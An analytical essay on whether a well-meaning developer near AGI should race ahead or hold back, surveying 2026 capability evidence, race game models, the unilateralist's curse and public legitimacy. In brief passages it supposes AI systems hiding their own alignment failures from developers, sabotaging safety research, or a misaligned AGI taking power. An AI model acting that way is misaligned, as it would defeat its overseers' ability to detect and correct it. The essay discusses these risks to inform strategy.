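# The Well-Meaning Developer Close to AGI: Political Pressures and the Choice to Disclose or Delay

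## The situation of a well-meaning developer about to reach AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it. Suppose one of them wants a good outcome for everyone and believes it will get there first. A less careful company or state may overtake it if it slows down. But if it continues, it may lose control of the system, or keep control and impose a transformation that nobody voted for.

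People inside the companies described this choice openly in September 2026. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual reason for carrying on anyway, that China would not pause.

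The worry about votes remains even if the technology works as intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and institutions kept making decisions at their old speed. It gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the pace. OpenAI's chief executive accepts part of the point in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), where he wrote that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not rest with AI labs alone.

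### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, defined it much more strictly in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, skill and job.

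A system could meet either definition and fail the other. A model might handle accounts, contracts, customer requests and most programming better than people do, yet pick research directions worse than a good scientist. It could well be AGI by OpenAI's definition, which requires only most valuable work, but not by Kokotajlo's, which allows no exceptions. Another model might outthink every specialist but have no capable robot to direct. It would satisfy Kokotajlo's definition, but OpenAI's Charter does not exclude physical work such as building, nursing or cooking, so the model might still fall short of the Charter's definition, depending on how much of the economy's value comes from work done by hand.

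Other definitions lie in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not specify which tasks or which humans.

A developer that announces AGI and a critic who denies it may agree on every fact about the model and differ only in how they define AGI. The definition matters because promises depend on it. In its Charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival could be two years from AGI by the Charter's definition and much further from it by Kokotajlo's. When OpenAI released GPT-6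 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and the head of the chip maker Nvidia spoke of the arrival of AGI. Within a week, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That puts the model beyond the best humans in mathematics but doesn't show how it compares with them in other fields.

### Three conditions that a developer can get wrong

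A developer faces this predicament only if it is well-meaning, close to AGI and ahead of other developers, and it may be mistaken in believing that it meets these conditions.

A developer in first place has a lead, which is the time its nearest rival would need to match the developer's current capability. The developer knows its own best model but sees mostly what its rivals release. It sees much less of their internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside a company before, or without, releasing it. (Internal deployment is also dangerous in itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that tests before release do not catch a model that misbehaves while staff are already using it.) In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. A developer that compares its internal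 model with its rivals' public ones will overstate its lead by that interval, so an apparent lead of six months could be no lead or a deficit of three months.

A state might also overtake every company. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, describe a "runway" that begins once the main theoretical breakthroughs are in place and large teams can divide up the remaining problems and solve them in parallel. From then on, more funding speeds up progress. The United States spent about 0.4% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and a similar share on the Apollo programme. Levin and Maas put the equivalent at roughly $80 billion a year. They allow that a state might begin such an effort in secret.

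A developer can just as easily misjudge how close it is to AGI. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on what would now be called AGI, and Levin and Maas conclude that it wrongly believed it was on the runway to AGI. A developer could also be very close without knowing it, because one last theoretical discovery might unlock abilities latent in existing systems.

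In 2020, Levin and Maas found it somewhat reassuring that no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and they thought a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project was beyond the private sector. Funding levels no longer offer that reassurance. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 came to about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported, although that is a single share sale and not a yearly budget. Investors can be as wrong as DARPA was, and they can expect large profits from systems well short of AGI.

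Of these things, a developer will probably find it hardest to judge whether it is well-meaning. Kokotajlo's list of ways AGI could go wrong includes a system that works exactly as its creators wished, but whose creators were vain, selfish or cavalier about risk, and better versions of them would have rejected the result. Kokotajlo also expects power on this scale to tempt people who started with good aims. For example, leaders who fear a trial for their earlier reckless decisions have a reason not to give power back. A developer that is well-meaning when it decides to go ahead may therefore no longer be well-meaning a year later.

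A developer's good intentions also do not automatically carry over to its AGI. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them. Kokotajlo argues that a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its developers and has wide access and permissions. The developer would meanwhile still believe that its AGI was safe.

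### Who is ahead in late 2026

On public evidence, no developer has a clear lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on it, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represent roughly four months of progress. That lead lasted about a week. On November 17, in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied with Anthropic's. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

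All of this concerns models that the public can examine. OpenAI has acknowledged holding a more powerful one, and even outsiders with access to Anthropic struggle to establish what it has. The evaluation non-profit METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rivals from learning anything confidential that would speed them up. A careful developer might well want that, but the redactions also prevent anyone else from checking whether Anthropic is ahead. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

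### How close the leaders are

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with around every seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

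The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. That error is small when forecasting the year a threshold will be crossed, but large for a developer with a four-month lead. METR's January 2026 update had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the trend itself.

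A more serious doubt is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it a year ago.

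OpenAI's account of its own work shows the same unevenness. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", it estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By METR's half-the-time rule, the agents' horizon on OpenAI's real work is very roughly three hours, about a ninth of the longest horizon on METR's tasks. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. If real work followed the same trend, a ninefold gap would close in about eleven months, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

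A leading developer in late 2026 therefore has good reason to think that AI will soon do much of its research. It also has a fair case that it is near AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, but the judgment tasks make the case considerably weaker for AGI in Kokotajlo's sense.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, could shorten the time left before AGI. METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Such a speedup can also affect how far one developer leads another. If two developers start level and AI doubles the pace of only one, then after six months that developer has made a year's progress, and its rival needs another six months to reach the same point. If both get the same boost, neither gains a lead.

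Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort yields more capable AI. Davidson found the supply of labour growing much faster than expected, and became much more confident that full automation of AI research is coming soon, but only moderately more confident in an explosion in capability. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a twofold speed-up without an obvious shortage of it does not rule out a shortage later.

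### The AI deployment problem

A developer in this position has to act before it can settle any of these questions. Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then both at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called this kind of predicament the "AI deployment problem". *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes it as the problem of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while uncertain how safe it is and how close others are to deploying their own. Karnofsky's impression was that the major labs wanted to do the right thing with such a system but had very little to say about what that would be. They also seemed to make pessimistic assumptions about what anyone else would do with one, even if it were aligned, and that pessimism is a large part of the case for going first.

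Four other parties have a stake in the developer's decision or power over it. The public would live with the result and bear much of the risk, usually without knowing what the newest internal models can do. The developer's own government can regulate the project, buy from it, or try to take it over. Rival companies can speed up, or agree to slow down if they trust the others to do the same. Foreign states can fund a competing effort, steal the model, or threaten the country where the developer works.

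## The argument that the careful developer should get there first

A developer that distrusts its rivals has a reason to hurry. If someone is going to build AGI anyway, it seems better for the most careful developer to do it. Anthropic has justified its existence in roughly this way. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the company describing its work as "a calculated bet". The company's reasoning is that if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, labs that focus on safety should be at the frontier.

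That bet asks only for a place at the frontier. The conclusion that the careful developer should get there first needs four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever this developer does.
2. Whoever builds it first gains control over what happens next, or at least a great deal of influence.
3. This developer is safer than the others.
4. Going first does not itself add much to the danger.

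The argument is weak if any of these assumptions is false. For example, if being first brings no control, a careless rival can still deploy a dangerous system a few months after the careful developer deploys a safe one.

### Whether someone else will build AGI anyway

Several companies are so close together that if one withdrew, the others would probably continue. Axios reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own.

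In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Karpf argues that technology follows money and that regulation affects which uses of a technology are profitable. A government could therefore change what the rivals do, although its rules have much less force over foreign companies.

The rivals' own statements also leave some doubt about whether they would build AGI regardless. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Altman later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed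 a slowdown in September. Their responses do not commit them to slowing down, but a rival willing to join a slowdown might not build AGI if the careful developer held back.

At least one careful person acted on this premise and came to regret it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and a bomb. Rotblat at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb too, and this started Britain's atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him.

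### What the first developer would gain

The largest benefit claimed for reaching AGI first is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AGI is supposed to provide one. AGI would automate most labour, large groups of AGI systems would speed up science and the economy, and the resulting wealth and technology would lead to military superiority. A more modest hope is that a big lead would improve safety. In a piece about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by then and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China.

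Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first AGI would be enough for dominance. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance then depends on the size of the lead, and in late 2026 the leading developers are at most a few months apart.

A lead is also hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that AI companies were generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level can stop a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. A state that falls behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Rivals can also catch up quickly without stealing anything. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead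 over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity.

Those figures come from before AI did much AI research. Recursive self-improvement could now widen a lead quickly if it speeds up only one developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but point out that very fast progress also raises the risk that nobody controls the result, in which case nobody holds the advantage.

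### Whether the careful developer really is safer

Developers can differ in safety only if the danger depends on what they do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it does, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a developer that puts more effort into these things could have better odds of avoiding disaster than its rivals.

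But several developers believe they are the careful one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, counts Amodei, Altman and Musk among leaders who have justified moving fast by claiming to be safer than their rivals. Amodei rejects this account of Anthropic's strategy, as described below. They cannot all be the safest, and neither outsiders nor the developers themselves can easily tell who is, since each developer sees little of what the others do internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

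A developer could also be the best at alignment and still not be safe in other ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe:

- A misaligned AGI takes power.
- People who control an aligned AGI use it to dominate others.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken institutions until they collapse.
- Competition leads people to hand power to AI systems bit by bit.

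Better alignment directly removes only the risk of a misaligned AGI. A careful developer that reaches AGI first might even make a preventive war more likely, because other states would see that they were about to lose.

Abiri also disputes the idea that getting there first ensures safety. Authoritarian states don't have to build AGI themselves if they can obtain someone else's and remove its safeguards. A developer that gets ahead by neglecting security may therefore end up supplying the rivals it wanted to beat. Abiri is criticizing governments that drop regulation to win the race, so the objection has less force against a developer that keeps strong security. But strong security takes time, which makes that developer less likely to be first.

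### Whether going first adds to the danger

There is a respectable case that a careful developer adds little danger by trying to reach AGI first. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to align them, since results from weaker models may not carry over. Capable models can also do some of the safety research themselves. And if a rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the careful developer does.

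Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that faster progress leaves less time for safety work. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. This need not halve the safety research they get done, because AI can speed that up too. But a developer under pressure will probably use most of its AI to improve capability, and faster AI progress doesn't speed up legislatures or treaty negotiations.

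The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to stop or hold back a system "capability restraint". Much safety research consists of tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous, and those tests are of little use to a developer that will go ahead whatever they show. This is a serious problem for the argument, because willingness to stop is a large part of what makes a developer careful, and a promise to be first takes that willingness away.

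Racing can also create the rival it was supposed to beat. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no true race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. They warned that a country that began to race might convince others that they had to race too. The same could happen between companies. Their description is now dated, given how executives talk about the race, but this is the kind of change they warned about.

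### A model of going first

Tan, a finance researcher, has turned the argument into a game of preemption, in which players act early because a rival would otherwise act first. There are two players, and the game ends when one of them deploys AGI. That player is the leader and the other is the follower. The payoffs depend on these quantities:

- **V** is the value of an aligned AGI.
- **I** is what the leader spends to deploy it.
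- **D** is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- **S** is the share of V that goes to the follower.
- **π** is the chance that the AGI is aligned. When the players differ, π_self is the developer's own chance and π_rival is its rival's.

In Tan's full model the chance of alignment improves with time spent on safety, but it is simpler to hold it fixed. If both players have the same π, the leader's payoff L and the follower's payoff F are:

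L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the expected cost of catastrophe, and it is the same in both lines. A misaligned AGI ruins the follower as thoroughly as the leader, so holding back offers no protection. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The size of the catastrophe, D, drops out of the comparison between leading and following, so a player will make the same choice whether D is a thousand or a million. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a bigger catastrophe makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that holds back expects to survive if its rival does too.

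Tan then compares two thresholds. Leading beats following once V exceeds V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π). Leading has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Between the two lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose that I is 10, D is 1,000, S is zero and both players have a 90% chance of alignment. V_P is then about 11 and V_S about 122, so an AGI worth 100 falls inside the region. If D doubles, V_S rises to about 233 and V_P stays where it was. The gap V_S − V_P therefore widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse. (Tan writes the difference the other way round, as V_P − V_S, which would shrink.)

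Now suppose that the developer believes it is safer than its rival, and that the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The leader's payoff uses π_self, but the follower's uses π_rival, because the rival would be the one deploying. The costs of catastrophe no longer cancel:

L − F = π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the extra reason to go first that comes from believing one's own system is safer. Let V be 100, I be 10 and D be 1,000, and let the chance of alignment be 90% for the developer's system and 80% for its rival's.

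| What happens | Calculation | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deploys | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 | −20 |
| The rival deploys | −0.2 × 1,000 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | No prize, no cost | 0 |

Leading is better than following by 180, of which 100 is the saviour premium. So the developer deploys, at an expected loss of 20, although both players would have been better off if neither had deployed. The prize hardly affects this choice, because even if the AGI were worth nothing, leading would yield −110, compared with −200 for following. And because the premium grows in proportion to D, the developer that most fears a catastrophe has the most reason to hurry.

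### How far the result depends on its assumptions

A well-meaning developer would count everyone's losses, not only its own. Tan does this for an imagined social planner, who adds the two players' payoffs and so counts D twice. On that basis, the developer's deployment yields −120 and the rival's yields −330, which widens the gap from 180 to 210. Good intentions therefore leave the pressure to go first in place, and in this example they slightly increase it.

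Counting everyone's losses does make the developer more sensitive to whether the rival would deploy. In the table above, the developer compares −20 with −200 because it treats the rival's deployment as certain. Suppose instead that if the developer holds back, there is some chance the rival deploys, and otherwise nobody does. A developer that counts only its own losses should go first if that chance is above 10%. One that counts everyone's should go first only above about 36%, because it has more to gain if both hold back. These thresholds are specific to the example, but they are low enough that "the rival might not deploy" is, on its own, a weak argument for holding back. The developer would need good evidence that the rival probably won't deploy.

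The developer's opinion of its own safety matters even more. Each percentage point by which it overrates its chance of alignment adds 10 to the saviour premium, as much as the cost of deploying. If its true chance is 80%, the same as its rival's, the premium disappears. If each player believes that it has a 90% chance and the other has 80%, both will calculate that they must go first, even though at least one of them is wrong about the chances.

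Now suppose the developer learns that its own chance is only 75%, below its rival's 80%. If it cared only about itself, it would still go first, because −185 is better than −200 and it would win the prize. If it counted everyone's losses, it would stand aside, since its own deployment would yield −435 and the rival's −330. A developer that is both careful and well-meaning should therefore be able to name a rival it would stand aside for, and outsiders can look for this. OpenAI's Charter contains a promise of this kind, although OpenAI has not had to keep it.

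The assumption that the winner takes everything matters less for the saviour premium than for the prize. If the leader and follower split the prize equally, the developer's preference for leading falls from 180 to 95, but the premium remains 100. The premium does depend on the game ending with the first deployment. If the rival can deploy its own, less safe system six months later, the careful developer has prevented nothing unless it can stop the rival or give the world a defence.

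Tan also predicts that limited disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach is weak evidence against this, because it involved one company and Altman remained in the race.

### When restraint can hold

In a different model, the fear of catastrophe does deter countries from accelerating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that simultaneously choose either a normal pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still reaches AGI first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, from catastrophe.

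Suppose that the other country keeps to the normal pace. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. Restraint is therefore stable when:

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 20 before subtracting c. If c is 30, each country gets 60 under mutual restraint and 50 by accelerating alone, so neither has a reason to accelerate alone. If c is only 10, accelerating alone gives a country 70. Both then accelerate and end up with 50 each, less than the 60 they would have had by holding back, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

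A high cost c makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the other country is already accelerating, both countries will incur c whatever this one does. With c at 30, accelerating too gives a payoff of 30, and holding back gives 10. c cancels out of the comparison, as D does in Tan's model. So the two models lead to the same choice against a rival that is already racing. They differ because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat it as a choice the rival has yet to make.

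Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Whether restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer depends on the size of c. When c is 30 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint survives as long as accelerating brings in no more than about 1 extra per round. If that chance is 50%, restraint can survive an extra return of up to 10, because the catastrophe is close enough to outweigh the revenue. When c is only 10, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. A developer near AGI should therefore care a great deal about whether its rivals share its view of the danger.

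The model assumes that they do, and that both countries have the same information. In reality, a rival that thinks c is small will accelerate even if c is large. Abraham and colleagues also note that a follower may have advantages of its own, since it can learn from the leader's work, and that these could change the game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position by revising the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. They first account for the extra dangers of a race, then allow for the possibility that the winner will not dominate.

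| What one party gets if | Supporters' view | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| it races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. On the supporters' view, racing is better whatever the other party does. After both revisions, a party gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing too (a payoff of 1 instead of 0), so a race between the two can still continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. They think no real opponent is like that, and that holding back makes an opponent less likely to race.

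Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes testing whether a rival is determined to race before going first. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. A serious drawback is that the developer could lose its lead during the pause.

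### Many careful developers

Even if every developer means well, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of developers. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several actors can take a step alone, because the actor that most overrates the step is the most likely to take it.

Suppose that five developers are each close to AGI and that none is ready to deploy it safely. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is ready. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake, even if none is selfish or unusually reckless. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

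Real developers' mistakes are not independent, because the developers use similar methods, read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would fall back to 10%, so the true figure for five developers probably lies between 10% and the figure for independent mistakes. But similar thinking also makes agreement among the developers weaker evidence that they are right.

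Leading AI companies will also tend to favour building AGI more than the wider group of people who could have tried to build it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. A scientist who considered AGI too dangerous to build, for example, is unlikely to be running a leading AI company.

The saviour premium is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, though Tan treats it as a form of the curse. The premium can push a developer forward even when it is right about everything, including its own superior safety, whereas the curse arises only when someone is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, which a developer claiming to be safer denies. Such a developer is still subject to the curse, because it can overrate its own safety too. Among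 several developers with equal odds, the one that most overrates itself will see the largest premium and have the strongest reason to move.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each actor should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. Actors can do this by demanding stronger evidence. In the paper's example, each actor's estimate of a project's value contains a random error of a typical size. A single actor can go ahead on any positive estimate. If there are two actors, each should wait until its estimate exceeds about half the typical error, and if there are four, until it exceeds the full typical error. Those able to act can also hold a vote, or at least honestly imagine one. A developer that thinks it is ready could ask whether most of its peers would agree if they saw the same evidence.

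The principle would have stopped some people who were probably right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They accept that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends it more strongly. But a leak that turns out badly may still be survivable, while deploying a misaligned AGI may not be, and the curse is worse when nobody can undo the action.

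The curse also applies to attempts to slow down. A pause that requires five developers to hold back fails if any one of them breaks away. If each has the same 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the pause fails 41% of the time.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's "race to the top" aims to show that a company can work responsibly and then to put pressure on other companies to do the same. He distinguished this from the similar-sounding argument for going first, in which a developer hurries to finish a safe system before a rival finishes a dangerous one. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use and shares risk analyses with the public. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost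 always become much more interested in the practice.

The argument for going first assumes that the careful developer must beat its rivals, whereas in a race to the top it tries to get them to copy its better practices. If they do, the case for going first weakens. In the earlier example, the saviour premium was 100 when the rival had an 80% chance of alignment. If the rival adopted better practices and its chance rose to 88%, the premium would fall to 20.

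Amodei concedes that the race to the top involves a tension, because a company in the lead has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This leaves open how much influence a lead adds and how much it speeds up the field. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy. The evidence is mostly the company's own account of its recruiting and decisions. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, so it had much to gain from staying in front.

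Amodei also keeps the argument for going first when the rivals are authoritarian states. In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The November essay repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He hopes that rival companies will follow a good example, but he still wants democracies to beat authoritarian states, and the objections about provoking a rival and losing time for safety apply to that race too. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

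The 2023 forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggests a way to hold developers to the argument. It recommends that labs admit they are doing something very dangerous because of the situation they are in, and name specific, checkable facts that would lead them to consider stopping. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders can't check what the company believes. A developer that justifies its work by pointing to its rivals' recklessness could instead promise to reconsider if a rival accepted a slowdown that inspectors could verify, or if independent tests found the rival's systems as safe as its own.

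## Why good intentions do not satisfy the public

One public complaint is about trust, because outsiders can't verify what a developer's leaders want or predict whether they will still want it in two years. The other is about legitimacy, the right to decide on other people's behalf. Even if outsiders could read the leaders' minds and check whether the company would stop when it promised to, part of the public would still object, because a developer with proven good motives may lack that right.

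An engineer planning a dam can face both complaints. Suppose the dam will bring cheap power to a million people and flood a valley where ten thousand live. The residents hire their own experts, who check the engineer's accounts and calculations and find nothing wrong. The residents now trust the engineer, but they still object that the water will cover their homes and that nobody asked them. More proof of the engineer's honesty would not resolve these objections. In most countries the engineer would need a permit from a public authority, usually after a hearing.

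The engineer could also have permission without deserving trust, if a legislature approved the dam because the engineer had falsified the figures. A developer of AGI needs both, and its decision endangers the whole world rather than one valley. Even if it put the chance of killing everyone at only 1%, it would be accepting about 80 million expected deaths, mostly among people who had never heard of its decision.

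### How good motives wear down

Investors can push a company toward recklessness just by asking for growth. The company hires staff and orders computing power because it expects to grow, and a delayed release then threatens salaries and contracts as well as profits. By the time safety and revenue conflict, the leaders have obligations they didn't have when they made their promises.

The wish to win is harder to notice, because it feels like concern about the rival. People who have competed with another company for years tend to think badly of its safety work and well of their own. The saviour premium then makes that opinion a reason to hurry. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but expects good intentions to become distorted in predictable ways.

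Leaders fear prosecution more with each thing their company hides. Suppose a developer skips a promised test to meet a deadline and finds months later that the model has been sabotaging safety research. Reporting the sabotage would reveal the skipped test. If the developer keeps quiet, it will have to admit that silence too in its next honest report. Leaders in this position have a personal reason to keep control of a system that could shield them from any court.

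Power can tempt people even when their values haven't changed. A company leader who thinks a parliament is slow and badly informed may be right in each case, and may override it each time for a good reason, but after ten such cases the parliament no longer decides anything. This can happen without anyone lying, so a leader's sincerity today is weak evidence of what the company will do next year.

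### Anthropic's share offering as a test

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made some of this pressure measurable in dollars. According to the Associated Press, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's close. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above that price by December 4, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by a tenth, shareholders would lose around $220 billion.

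Karpf had already concluded in September, when the company was preparing the sale, that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but that he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. However, a well-meaning company might sell shares for the same reason as a greedy one. If it believes that a careful lab must stay at the frontier, it needs the money to stay there, so outsiders can't tell from the sale alone which kind of company it is.

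A better test is whether Anthropic makes sacrifices that its rivals don't. Amodei called for a slowdown both before the sale and in the month it took place. That carried some risk, because warnings about a company's own product can frighten its investors. But most of his proposals would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and Karpf complains that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic. The main step that Anthropic committed to alone was to let outside evaluators in, which is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a profitable model.

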